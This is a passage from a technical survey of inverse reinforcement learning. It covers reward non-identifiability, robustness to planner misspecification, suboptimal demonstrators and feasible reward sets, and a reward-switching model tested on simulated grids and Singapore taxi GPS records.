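Data about how the person decides could also help, because different decision procedures, serving different goals, can produce the same action. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. She calls. If she estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were good, she wants the money. If she estimated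 them from Bob's confident manner and called because they looked bad, she wants to lose to him.

To use this evidence, the observer has to know what the parts of the procedure mean. A program variable named "probability of winning" might hold something else, and a human brain has no labelled variables. Alice's behaviour in other hands, such as one in which she knew Bob's cards, would convince most of us without evidence from inside her head. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we would also be relying on normative assumptions to interpret those hands.

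### The boundaries are a free choice

Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. This requirement would exclude the three degenerate pairs, because each has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Armstrong and Mindermann answer in a footnote that one can split the state space in two, then use the reflex planner in one part and the reward that favours whatever the person does in the other. The combined pair meets the requirement but explains no more than the degenerate pairs do.

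An observer who fits local rewards has to decide how to divide the state space into regions. There are 15 ways to divide four places into regions and 115,975 ways to divide ten. The choice can determine what counts as a mistake. Suppose a man always takes the quickest route across town, except at one crossing, where he turns left although turning right would be quicker. If the observer treats the whole town as one region, the left turn looks like a mistake. But if the crossing is its own region, some reward fits the turn exactly, as it would at any single crossing, and the man appears to have a different goal there.

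The number of mirror images grows too. If the exit values of neighbouring regions don't have to agree, the observer can reverse the planner, the reward and the exit values in one region without changing the others. A town with five regions then has $2^5=32$ combinations of ordinary and reversed accounts, all of which predict the same behaviour.

Most of this freedom disappears if the observer assumes the same soft-optimal planner everywhere. A single reward can then fail to fit a large region, as happens when a ten-by-ten block of crossings violates any of its 162 conditions. A penalty on the number of regions also gives the observer a reason to merge regions that a single reward can explain. But the shared planner and the penalty are normative assumptions too. An observer who fits local rewards this way assumes that people change goals more readily than they make systematic mistakes.

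### How wrong the planner may be

No model of human planning is exactly right, so it matters how much error an observer can afford. Skalse and Abate answered this precisely for the common models. They call a planner a behavioural model. The observer assumes a model $f$, while the agent really follows a model $g$. Two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if it meets these conditions:

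- Whenever $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent, so the observer infers a reward equivalent to the true one.
- Whenever $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, the rewards are also equivalent, so the observer would have succeeded with the right model.
- Every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can produce, and $f$ and $g$ are different.

Let $\Pi^+$ be the set of policies that give every action a positive probability in every state. Let $F$ be the set of models that return policies in $\Pi^+$ and whose most probable actions, in every state, are exactly the optimal actions. Skalse and Abate's theorem is then:

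> If $f\in F$ and $f$ can produce every policy in $\Pi^+$, then $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if and only if $g\in F$ and $g\neq f$.

The soft-optimal formula satisfies the condition on $f$ when $Q$ is calculated as if all later choices were optimal. The guarantee therefore holds even if an observer using the formula is wrong about how often the agent errs and which errors are more common, as long as the agent's most frequent choice in each state is optimal. It no longer holds if a habit leads the agent to choose a suboptimal action more than half the time in some state.

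Suppose the woman wants only to be home, with a reward of 1 for each period there and 0 for the park, but takes the park path on 60 per cent of evenings out of habit. An observer who assumes soft optimality with $\sigma=1$ will infer that the path is worth 0.41 more to her than the street. If the observer also assumes that rewards depend only on the state, they will conclude that she values a period in the park 0.45 more than a period at home. Recording more evenings would only make the observer more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

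Local inference keeps the woman's habit at the square from distorting the reward inferred for the other side of town, if the observer gets that region's exit values from another source or leaves them unspecified.

The guarantee is weaker if the observer needs the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, for instance to compare two imperfect plans. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer's model of the agent can then be wrong only about the noise level $\sigma$. The same holds for the version of soft optimality in which the agent accounts for its own later noise. Assuming strict optimality is even riskier, because that model isn't robust to any misspecification.

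Nearly all models also require the right discount factor. Suppose the woman's reward might include −18 for entering the park and +20 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, these cancel at the square, because −18 + 0.9 × 20 = 0. An observer who assumes 0.9 therefore can't tell whether her reward includes them. But if her real discount factor is 0.99, they add 1.8 to the park path, which outweighs the street's advantage of 0.99. The observer may therefore infer a reward function that favours the park when the street is better for her.

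The example suggests that a small error in the discount factor can matter, although Skalse and Abate presumed it would do little harm and left the question for later work. With rewards of −9,000 and +10,000, a real discount factor of 0.901 is enough to reverse her best route. Most observers would reject such enormous rewards, but doing so again requires an assumption about what people's rewards look like.

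Skalse and Abate (2024) returned to the problem in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and is zero exactly when both functions rank all policies the same way. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers is less suitable because it can be huge for rewards that differ only in scale and tiny for rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

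### Information that the observer lacks

Sometimes the agent's planner is fine and the fault is in the record. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. If the hospital's data leave out blood pressure, standard IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. (Gaps in the recorded path, such as a lost GPS signal, are a separate problem. Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, deal with it by computing the likelihood of the incomplete path directly.)

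Benac and colleagues assume that the decision-makers are experts and ask how much information would have to be missing for their actions to look near-optimal. Their method first fits one shared reward $\bar r$ to all the records. It then freezes this reward and adds small adjustments for each recorded episode $n$, such as one patient's stay in hospital:

$$r_n(x,a)=\bar r(x,a)+\sum_{k}\kappa(x,\mu_k)\,z_{n,k,a}$$

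Here $x$ is the recorded part of the state, and $\kappa(x,\mu_k)$ is a bell-shaped bump around a point $\mu_k$. The number $z_{n,k,a}$ is how much the bump raises or lowers the reward for action $a$ in that episode. The method searches for adjustments that explain the actions and have a small total size, which it uses to measure missing information.

The first test used simulated walks in which a hidden variable determined whether the agent went left or right at a fork. Standard IRL predicted almost every action away from the fork but only 67.9 per cent of those near it. The adjustments raised accuracy near the fork to 99.6 per cent, and their average size was 1.2. With two forks and one hidden variable that controlled both, the average size was 1.1. With a separate hidden variable for each fork, it rose to 2.7. The average size therefore increased with the amount of hidden information, even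 when the number of forks stayed the same.

The researchers then used intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. When time was the only variable included, standard IRL matched 54.8 per cent of the clinicians' actions, and the adjustments averaged 13.66 in size. Adding variables that carry little information about treatment barely changed either number. With all recorded variables included, the match rose to 63.2 per cent and the average size fell to 5.63. With the adjustments, the match was about 90 per cent in every case.

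That last figure is weak evidence that information was missing, because the method fits each episode's adjustments to that episode's own actions. The fall from 13.66 to 5.63 is stronger evidence, because part of the apparent inconsistency disappeared when the observer could see more of what the clinicians saw. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 5.63 comes from bedside information that never reached the database, rather than from mistakes or differences between doctors.

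The adjustments are local rewards, since each one changes the reward in one part of the state space for one episode. An observer who believed that doctors have different aims could fit the same numbers and interpret them as differences in goals. One way to test that interpretation is to record more variables and see whether the adjustments shrink, as Benac and colleagues did. If the doctors' aims differ, recording the patients' blood pressure shouldn't make the adjustments disappear.

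### One reward, imperfectly pursued

The main alternative to local rewards is to keep one reward for the whole state space and allow the agent to fall short of the optimum by a limited amount. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) develop this approach in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* for several imperfect demonstrators who share one true reward.

They describe each demonstrator by an occupancy measure $d(s,a)$, the share of time the demonstrator spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with less weight on later periods. The shares add up to 1, and the average reward under $r$ is $r^{\top}d$, the sum of all rewards weighted by these shares. A demonstrator's suboptimality is the gap between the best achievable average and their own:

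$$\text{SubOpt}(r,d)=\max_{\tilde d}\, r^{\top}\tilde d-r^{\top}d$$

For each demonstrator $k$, the observer sets a limit $\epsilon^k$ on this gap. A reward is feasible for that demonstrator if it keeps the gap within the limit, and the joint feasible set contains the rewards that are feasible for all demonstrators. Each reward's values must be non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes its scale. These conditions are all linear, so a computer can search the set efficiently.

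In the walk home, let $h$ again be the reward for a period at home and $x$ the reward for a period in the park. Suppose we know that the woman, who always takes the park path, falls short of her best discounted total by at most 0.27. The path is worth $0.9(h-x)$ less to her than the street, so $x$ can be at most 0.3 below $h$. Her neighbour has the same preferences and the same limit but always takes the street, so $x$ can be at most 0.3 above $h$. Together, their walks place $x$ within 0.3 of $h$, although one of them may be making a mistake every evening. An observer who fitted a separate reward to each would conclude that they want different things.

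Every new demonstrator adds a condition, so the feasible set can only shrink or stay the same. Kim and colleagues prove that it strictly shrinks if

$$\epsilon'<\frac{\alpha}{|Z|}$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the newcomer's limit, $Z$ is the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and $\alpha$ is the share of time the newcomer spends outside $Z$. To see why, consider a reward that is the same for every pair in $Z$ and zero elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under it, so it was in the feasible set. The newcomer falls short by exactly $\alpha/|Z|$, so a smaller limit rules it out. The division by $|Z|$ comes from the rule that rewards add up to 1. If each reward could be as high as 1, the condition would simply be $\epsilon'<\alpha$.

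This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The set shrinks exactly when it contains a reward under which the new demonstrator's behaviour is further from optimal than $\epsilon'$ allows. A new demonstrator is therefore useful when their behaviour is hard to explain with the current candidate rewards.

### Recovering the reward without an expert

Kim and colleagues also ask how close the feasible set comes to the rewards that a perfect demonstrator, with occupancy measure $d^*$, would reveal. They measure the error by how suboptimal $d^*$ could be under any reward still in the set. For both bounds, they assume that the declared limits don't exclude the true rewards.

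The first bound applies when the demonstrators are nearly optimal. If some weighted average of their occupancy measures is close to $d^*$, the error is at most the distance from that average to $d^*$ plus the same weighted average of their limits. Demonstrators who are good at different things can together give a small bound, because only their average has to be close to $d^*$.

The second bound allows every demonstrator to be far from optimal, but it requires the observer to know almost exactly how suboptimal they are. Consider a wrong reward $\tilde r$ under which the perfect demonstrator $d^*$ would be suboptimal by more than $\delta$. Suppose that for some reward $r'$ under which $d^*$ is optimal, a demonstrator $k$ falls short by between $\epsilon^k-\delta$ and $\epsilon^k$, and that moving from $r'$ to $\tilde r$ increases the gap between $d^*$ and $k$. Then under $\tilde r$, $k$ does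 worse than $d^*$ by more than $\epsilon^k-\delta$, and $d^*$ falls short of the optimum by more than $\delta$. So $k$ is more than $\epsilon^k$ below the optimum, which rules out $\tilde r$. If there is such a demonstrator for every wrong reward of this kind, the error is at most $\delta$.

The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that carry an agent to another place. In one series, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth knew them all. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. The comparison method assumed that the demonstrators were soft-optimal and fitted one reward to all the data. The table gives the perfect demonstrator's suboptimality under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

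| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Soft-optimal | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Soft-optimal | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The soft-optimal method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often. Nineteen of the twenty single-portal demonstrators walk past any given portal, so walking past it looks like a preference.

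A test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave similar results. The task was to solve arithmetic problems by calling five tools, and each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one correctly. Kim and colleagues measured how often the trained model scored a fully correct answer above an answer with at most one faulty call. With their method, it did so in 70.2 per cent of cases on average, rising from 63.7 per cent with one demonstrator to 75.2 per cent with all five. With the soft-optimal method, it did so in 32.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent that a constant reward would achieve.

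Both tests suit the method well because different demonstrators lack different knowledge and, for each part, at least one of them gets it right. If everyone in a town walked past the same useful shortcut, no demonstrator would reveal the mistake, and the feasible set would still contain rewards under which the shortcut is worthless.

### Who sets the limit

The feasible set always contains the constant reward. Kim and colleagues avoid selecting this reward by choosing the one that most separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be bad, such as acting at random. Their method also requires the limits $\epsilon^k$. If these are unknown, they suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking how well the results generalize to other data.

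A tight limit excludes the possibility that the woman pursues the opposite of her wishes, unless all her options are about equally good under the reversed reward. But the limit is an assumption about how rational she is, and an observer can't infer it from her walks. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. Suppose she really has $h=1$ and $x=0$, and takes the park path out of habit, losing 0.9 every evening. An observer who sets the limit at 0.27 will infer that $x$ is at least 0.7 and exclude her true reward. Raising the limit to 0.9 keeps the true reward, but also every reward that makes the park more attractive.

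According to Kim and colleagues, earlier work by Poiani and colleagues (2024) showed that suboptimal demonstrators shrink the feasible set, but assumed that the observer also had an optimal demonstrator. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the definition to a demonstrator whose suboptimality lies in a known range from $L$ to $U$. If $L$ is above zero, the constant reward is ruled out, because nobody is suboptimal under it, but the observer must be sure that the demonstrator is suboptimal by at least $L$.

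Lazzati and colleagues also propose measuring how compatible a reward is with the demonstrations, instead of only asking whether it is compatible. In the basic case, a reward is more compatible the closer the demonstrator is to optimal under it. Their main reason is that no algorithm can efficiently learn the full feasible set when the number of states is very large, which they prove holds even if rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features. Their algorithm for classifying rewards by compatibility needs an amount of data that depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

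A graded measure also lets an observer compare one global reward with a set of local ones. By a standard identity, the suboptimality of a demonstrator splits exactly into contributions from each state and action:

$$\text{SubOpt}(r,d)=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\big[V(s)-Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $V$ and $Q$ are the optimal values under $r$, so the bracket is what the agent loses by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Summing the terms for a region gives its share of the total loss. For the woman with a habit, the whole loss comes from the square. If the losses under a reward are small and spread across town, general carelessness is a natural explanation, and new region boundaries would help little. If nearly all the loss comes from one crossing, the observer can look there for a local goal, a local habit or missing information, such as a barrier that only the walker could see.

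## Simulation and taxi records: learning several rewards and the switches between them

If most of an agent's losses come from one crossing, one possible explanation is that the agent changed goals there. To examine this, the observer needs a method that infers both the goals and where the agent switches between them. Nguyen and colleagues developed such a method in their 2015 paper and tried it on two simulated worlds and on taxi journeys in Singapore. It extends an earlier method for agents whose goal may differ from one journey to the next but doesn't change during a journey.

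### One reward for each journey

A driver may want to reach the shops safely on one day and rush to a meeting on the next. The observer usually has only the recorded journeys, with no labels for the driver's purpose. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) showed how to sort such journeys into groups while inferring a reward for each group.

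For a single group, their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the agent is soft-optimal. It then adjusts the weights step by step to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. In one example, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid to a goal by a shortest route that avoids some puddles. The best weights are highest for the goal, and lower for puddles than for dry ground. The agent may have missed the puddles by luck, but its path is more probable if it avoided them on purpose.

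When there are several groups, the observer knows neither the groups nor their rewards, though either would be easy to infer from the other. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues therefore use expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard technique for incomplete data. The program starts with random rewards and repeats two steps. In the expectation step, it calculates the probability that each journey belongs to each group, using the group's share of all journeys and how well the group's reward predicts the journey's actions. In the maximisation step, it infers each group's reward again, weighting each journey by its probability of belonging to the group.

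The researchers tested this on twelve paths through the puddle grid, five from an agent who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. They allowed five groups, but the program found only two distinct policies, and the other three were copies. In a driving simulation, a person imitated four kinds of driver, from a safe one to one who hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road. The program was then shown a new drive in one of these styles and had to drive well by that style's standards. It did better when it had grouped the earlier drives by reward than when it had fitted a single reward to all of them.

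This method can't describe the woman who turns round halfway down the street, because it has to explain her whole walk with one reward.

### Rewards that change on the way

Nguyen and colleagues keep the weighted features and the soft-optimal agent, but allow the active reward to change during a journey. Their model has a finite set of reward functions

$$r_\theta(s)=\theta^{\top}\phi_s$$

where $\phi_s$ lists the features of state $s$ and $\theta$ gives their weights. Each reward function has its own weights. The observer sees the agent's states and actions but never sees which reward is active.

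On arriving in a state, the agent either keeps its active reward or switches to another. It then chooses an action under the reward that is now active, and the environment moves it to the next state. The probability of a switch depends on the state and on the reward that was active on arrival. If the observer has no information about what triggers switches, the model has a separate set of probabilities for every state the agent visited. If the observer has recorded features $\psi_s$ that may trigger them, such as the speed of traffic, the model uses a logistic formula. An agent that arrives in state $s$ with reward $r$ active will continue with reward $r'$ with probability

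$$\tau(r,s,r')=\frac{\exp\{\omega_{rr'}^{\top}\psi_s\}}{1+\sum_{\bar r\neq r_0}\exp\{\omega_{r\bar r}^{\top}\psi_s\}}$$

The weights $\omega$ determine how much each feature encourages or discourages each switch. The formula applies to every reward $r'$ except an arbitrarily chosen reference reward $r_0$, which receives the remaining probability.

The formula reduces the number of unknowns. In a network of 193 road segments with two rewards, separate probabilities for each state would mean 386 unknowns, while the formula needs only four weights if there are two features. It can also predict switches in places the agent never visited.

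Agents in this model don't foresee their own switches. They work out a policy for each reward beforehand, as if that reward would stay active forever. Nguyen and colleagues justify this by pointing out that an agent often learns the features that trigger a switch only when it reaches a state. Unlike the method of Shehab and colleagues, the model therefore suits sudden changes of mind, but not someone who takes another street because she knows the smell of the bakery will tempt her.

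### Learning the rewards and dividing the journeys

The program again uses EM. In the expectation step, it calculates the probability that each reward was active at each moment of each journey, and the probability of each possible switch. These calculations use the whole journey, so the agent's later actions can change the estimate of which reward was active earlier.

In the maximisation step, the program can update each kind of unknown separately. It estimates the probability of starting with each reward by averaging over the journeys. For the weights of a reward $r$, it climbs towards the highest value of

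$$\sum_{n}\sum_{t}P(r\text{ is active at step }t\text{ of journey }n)\,\log\pi_r(a^n_t|s^n_t)$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the soft-optimal policy for $r$, and $s^n_t$ and $a^n_t$ are the recorded state and action. This is ordinary IRL with each action weighted by the probability that $r$ was active when the agent took it. When each state has its own switching probabilities, the program estimates the probability of switching from $r$ to $r'$ in a state by dividing the expected number of those switches by the expected number of arrivals there with $r$ active. With the logistic formula, it adjusts the weights $\omega$ gradually, as it does for the rewards.

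Repeating the two steps never makes the recorded journeys less probable under the model, but the program may stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran it from 20 random starting points in each test and kept the best result.

Once the program has learned the model, it uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the most probable sequence of active rewards for a journey. Let $v_t(r)$ be the probability of the best sequence that ends with $r$ active at step $t$. The algorithm calculates it from the step before:

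$$v_t(r)=\pi_r(a_t|s_t)\,\max_{r'}\big[v_{t-1}(r')\,\tau(r',s_t,r)\big]$$

(The full formula includes the environment's transition probabilities, but these are the same for every sequence of rewards.) At the end of the journey, the algorithm picks the reward with the highest $v$ and traces the choices back to the start. Each stretch with the same active reward is a segment.

The woman's walk gives a small example. She takes the street, turns round halfway and then takes the park path. Suppose she has two possible rewards, one for getting home and one for being in the park. At each step she does what suits the active reward with probability 0.9 and what suits the other with probability 0.1. Either reward is equally likely at the start, and she switches with probability 0.2 at each new state. If she switched from home to park halfway down the street, the probability of her walk is

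$$0.5\times0.9\times(0.2\times0.9)\times(0.8\times0.9)=0.058$$

If she wanted the park all along and took the street by mistake, it is

$$0.5\times0.1\times(0.8\times0.9)\times(0.8\times0.9)=0.026$$

The Viterbi algorithm therefore selects a sequence in which her goal changes. But when all eight possible sequences are taken into account, this one has a probability of only 61 per cent, and there is a 27 per cent chance that she simply made a mistake at the start.

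If $q$ is the probability of a switch, the change of goal is $9q/(1-q)$ times as probable as the mistake. The two are equally probable when $q$ is 0.1, and below that the algorithm would infer a mistake. It can therefore distinguish a new goal from a mistake only by comparing how often goals change with how often the agent errs. It learns both rates from the records, assuming that errors follow the soft-optimal formula. A habit that leads the woman down the street every evening violates that assumption, and the algorithm is likely to treat the habit as a goal.

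### Two simulated grids

Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with that of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, which they obtained by fixing the probability of a switch at zero. In every test, they scored the methods by the average log-likelihood of the available journeys, which is higher when the model assigns higher probability to the recorded states and actions.

Each of the 25 cells in Grid A is land, water or an obstacle, and every move succeeds with probability 0.85. The simulated expert has two rewards. Both give 30 for the destination, but one also gives 20 for each period on land and the other gives 20 for each period on water. The expert can switch between them only in two cells, in the middle of opposite sides of the grid. There it changes from the land reward to the water reward with probability 0.7, and from water to land with probability 0.5. The program was given the number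 of rewards but no features that might explain the switches, so it estimated separate switching probabilities for each cell.

The switching method scored far higher than the baseline, and with more journeys it came close to the score of the expert's true model. Some of its estimates of the switching probabilities were still poor, because few journeys reached the relevant cell with the relevant reward active. Since such journeys were rare, these errors barely lowered the score. A high score is therefore of little help to an observer who wants to know why agents change their minds at a rarely visited place.

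In grid B, one reward gives 30 for reaching the destination and the other gives 30 for returning to the origin. Some cells contain barriers, which can make the expert turn back. The switching features are a 1 for a barrier (0 otherwise) and a constant 1. For an expert heading to the destination, the weights for carrying on are −11 and 12. At a barrier, they add up to −11 + 12 = 1, so the expert turns back with probability

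$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1}}=0.269$$

In an open cell, only the constant counts, and the probability of turning back is $1/(1+e^{12})$, or about six in a million.

The researchers removed every journey that passed through one barrier cell. The program's estimates of the switching probabilities were still very close to the true ones, even in that cell, and its overall score was again higher than the baseline's and comparable to the expert's. The result for the unvisited cell is less impressive than it sounds, because the cell has exactly the same two features as every other barrier. The formula has to give them all the same probabilities, so the program only needed to learn from the other barriers. A harder test would have used barriers of different heights and left one height out of the records.

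Both simulated experts followed the switching model exactly. The grid experiments therefore show that the program, unlike the baseline, can learn from an agent that fits this model, but they don't show whether real agents fit it.

### Taxis in Singapore

For a test on real behaviour, Nguyen and colleagues used GPS records of 59 taxis from the company Comfort, all with the same origin and destination. They matched the records to a network of 193 road segments. Each segment had seven features. Six showed which of six named roads it belonged to, if any, and the seventh gave its shortest-path distance from the destination. They assumed that all the drivers shared two reward functions and that switches between them depended on the taxi's speed. They chose two reward functions because two of the learned functions were similar when they tried three.

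The switching method again scored higher than the baseline. One of its rewards had a weight of −49 for distance from the destination and 35.7 for Jalan Bukit Merah, the road on the shortest route. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as an intention to drive directly to the destination. The other reward had weights of 30.5 for Depot Road and 23.7 for Jalan Bukit Merah, which they interpret as an intention to detour to one of these roads. Both of the baseline's rewards resembled the direct one, so the baseline missed the detour.

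The learned switches go mostly from the detour reward to the direct reward. A driver with the direct reward is very unlikely to change to the detour reward at any speed, while a driver with the detour reward tends to keep it at low speed and switch at high speed. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a driver starts with the detour reward on a slip road leading off an expressway. When he turns into Alexandra Road on the way to Depot Road, the inferred reward changes to the direct one and stays the same until he reaches his destination. They explain that the slip road climbs, which slows the taxi, and that the driver can go faster on the flat road afterwards.

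This example raises doubts about the labels. The direct reward is active while the driver travels along Depot Road, which is the detour itself. The detour reward covers only the slip road, so it mainly explains one turn. After that turn, Depot Road may well be a direct route from where he is. A reward that explains one choice, at this or any other crossing, is weak evidence of a separate goal. The detour reward is restricted because it has to use the same seven weights everywhere, but the driver may still have missed a turning, followed a passenger's instructions or seen a queue ahead.

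Speed may not be the cause of the switch either. On this journey the taxi is slow because of the slope, so low speed also indicates where the taxi is. If the other drivers also began on the slip road, it is hard to tell from the records whether a driver gives up a detour when the traffic speeds up or makes a different choice at that junction. Journeys with different starting points would help, as would records from days when the slip road was fast and the other roads were slow. Asking the drivers would provide more direct evidence about their intentions.

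### What the reviewers questioned

The conference published four reviews of the paper and a reply from Nguyen and colleagues. Several of the reviewers' objections concern what the observer must know in advance.

The user must specify the number of rewards in advance. Nguyen and colleagues replied that a Bayesian method could learn this number from the data, but left that for future work. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, had already used such a method for agents with one reward per journey. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *CoMI-IRL*, write that recent methods for experts with different intentions still typically require the number of kinds of behaviour to be known. In the taxi test, Nguyen and colleagues tried three rewards and found that two of them were similar. This is a sensible check, but it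 doesn't show that two rewards are better than one.

The observer must also know how actions lead from one state to the next. According to the reply, the observer could estimate this from the recorded moves or learn it along with everything else in the EM algorithm. The problem is small on a road network, because a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. It is harder where experts rarely take some actions, because the observer must know where those actions lead in order to calculate the value of the alternatives an expert rejected.

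One reviewer asked why the active reward couldn't be part of a hidden state. Methods already existed for inferring rewards in partially observable environments, where an agent has only incomplete information about its state. Nguyen and colleagues replied that those methods need a model of what the agent observes in each state, and that the records are not enough to specify or learn one. They add in the paper that an agent that can't know the switching features in advance can't plan for future switches, so the problem can't be reduced to a single reward on a larger set of states.

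The two views imply different behaviour. If the expert in grid B planned with its switching probabilities in mind, it would know, while it wanted to reach the destination, that barriers might turn it back. It would then take a longer route to avoid them if the delay was short enough. The expert in Nguyen and colleagues' model ignores this risk and walks up to a barrier whenever one lies on the best route. Records of agents who knew where the barriers were could therefore show which view fits better.

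Another reviewer asked why speed should trigger a change of reward when it could be part of the reward. A driver who dislikes slow roads could then have one constant goal. The reply was that a driver learns the speed on a road only by driving there, so he can't use it to plan his route. The reviewer then found the setting more sensible. But experienced taxi drivers surely have some idea of which roads are slow at which times of day. If the reward included expected speed, and surprises on the road were treated as new information, a single reward might explain some of the detours.

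### Would more features make one reward enough?

The same doubt applies to the grids, where each cell has only two or three features. One reviewer called this the main problem with the experiments, because a single reward built as a weighted sum of so few features could hardly be expected to explain the expert's behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues agreed that a single reward would sometimes be enough if there were more features, but said they were interested in the cases where no single reward is enough.

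Whether grid A is such a case depends on the features. If every cell had its own weight, a single reward could favour water before a switching cell and land after it, which would explain a walk that changes from water to land. It still couldn't explain why two walkers in the same cell behave differently depending on how they got there. To explain that, the observer needs a hidden reward, a state that includes something about the past, or separate groups of walks.

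With better features and enough groups, the baseline might come close to the switching model. A reviewer asked whether it would do as well with enough data and enough rewards, and Nguyen and colleagues answered that it would not, because it cannot change the reward during a journey. This is correct for the features they used. But a walk that passes one switching cell can only go from land to land, land to water, water to land or water to water. With a weight for every cell, the baseline could approximate these patterns with four groups, as long as walkers didn't return to cells they had left. The switching model needs only two rewards and would cope better with longer journeys, where the number of patterns doubles at each switching point. Its advantage on a short journey is therefore partly that it needs fewer rewards, and the experiments don't measure how large the advantage would be against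 a baseline with better features.

### Likelihood as the measure of success

The program searches for the model that makes the journeys most probable, and the researchers also scored the model by how probable it made the journeys. A reviewer thought a more relevant test would measure how well an agent would do if it acted on the learned rewards. Nguyen and colleagues replied that this requires the true rewards, which are rarely available for real data. That is a good answer for the taxis, but the researchers had chosen the rewards for the two grids themselves and could have reported how closely the learned rewards matched them.

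Some evidence suggests that likelihood is a reasonable substitute. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared seven algorithms in a test with a single expert on a 16-by-16 grid, and those that made the expert's journeys more probable mostly earned more reward too. With several experts, the relation is less reliable. *LiMIIRL* (2021) reports that EM often settles on solutions with a good likelihood but poor rewards. It proposes grouping the journeys by their features first, so that EM starts from a better place than a random one. Random restarts, which Nguyen and colleagues used, help only if the solution with the best likelihood also has the right rewards.

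Comparing likelihoods also favours the switching model, because the baseline is the same model with switching turned off. On the journeys used for fitting, the best switching model can therefore never do worse, apart from negligible differences due to the logistic formula. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting the models to some of the journeys and scoring them on all of them. But the score still mixes journeys used for fitting with new ones, and when they fit the models to data from all 59 taxis, no new ones are left. A score based only on new journeys would have answered a reviewer's question about overfitting. Nguyen and colleagues replied that limiting the number of rewards can limit overfitting.

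### From switches back to regions

The switching model can represent the regions of the founding question as a special case. If an agent adopts a place's reward as soon as it arrives there, regardless of its previous reward, the places with the same reward form a region. An observer can look for such regions by estimating the switching probabilities for each state and checking whether they depend on the reward that was active on arrival.

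Neither simulated expert had rewards fixed by location. In grid A, the expert carries its reward from cell to cell and may change it at only two of them, so two experts in the same cell can have different rewards. In the taxi example, the reward does seem to depend on location, with one reward on the slip road and another everywhere else. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a change of intention, but they do not compare their model with one that ties each reward to a fixed stretch of road.

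The model computes each policy as if the active reward applied everywhere and forever, so the same few weights that explain behaviour inside the region also determine the value of every exit. The observer therefore can't choose a separate value for each exit, which makes it much harder to fit a reward to random behaviour. But the observer must assume that the agent ignores what it will want after it leaves the region.

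Suppose a woman cares only about speed on the motorway and only about quiet in the town. If she knows this, she will choose a motorway exit that leads to quiet streets, even if another is quicker. Under the switching model, she would choose the exit for speed alone. The program will therefore treat her actual choice as an error, or infer that she began to care about quiet before leaving the motorway. Either way, it will misjudge her goals near the boundary, where accuracy matters most for dividing behaviour into regions.

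The paper therefore gives a workable answer to a narrower question than the founding one. If an agent pursues each of its goals almost optimally, doesn't foresee changes of goal, and has rewards that depend on features the observer knows, the program can learn a model that predicts its behaviour well. Nguyen and colleagues don't prove that the journeys determine the rewards, and their agent is never strongly irrational, because each action is soft-optimal for the active reward. To find out whether the taxi drivers really changed their goals, researchers would also have to fit a model with a single reward and a planner that makes systematic mistakes, such as a habitual turn off the slip road, and compare the two models on journeys that weren't used to fit either.

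## Simulation: other ways to fit rewards locally

Nguyen and colleagues' switching model needs a policy for the whole map under each candidate reward. Calculating such a policy is often impractical for a robot arm, whose joints can take any angle and speed. Levine and Koltun avoided the calculation by comparing the recorded path only with nearby paths. Other researchers still calculated full policies but divided the behaviour differently, for instance by the places an agent seems to be heading for.

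### A likelihood for nearby paths

Levine and Koltun treat all the actions on a path as one long list of numbers $u$, such as a car's steering and acceleration at every moment. Every action has a certain outcome, so the starting point and $u$ determine the path. Let $r(u)$ be the total reward along it. The agent is soft-optimal in its choice of whole paths, with probability density

$$P(u)=\frac{e^{r(u)}}{\int e^{r(\tilde u)}\,d\tilde u}$$

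The integral covers every path the agent could have taken, which makes it hard to compute. Levine and Koltun therefore replace the total reward with a second-order expansion around the recorded path:

$$r(\tilde u)\approx r(u)+(\tilde u-u)^{\top}g+\tfrac12(\tilde u-u)^{\top}H(\tilde u-u)$$

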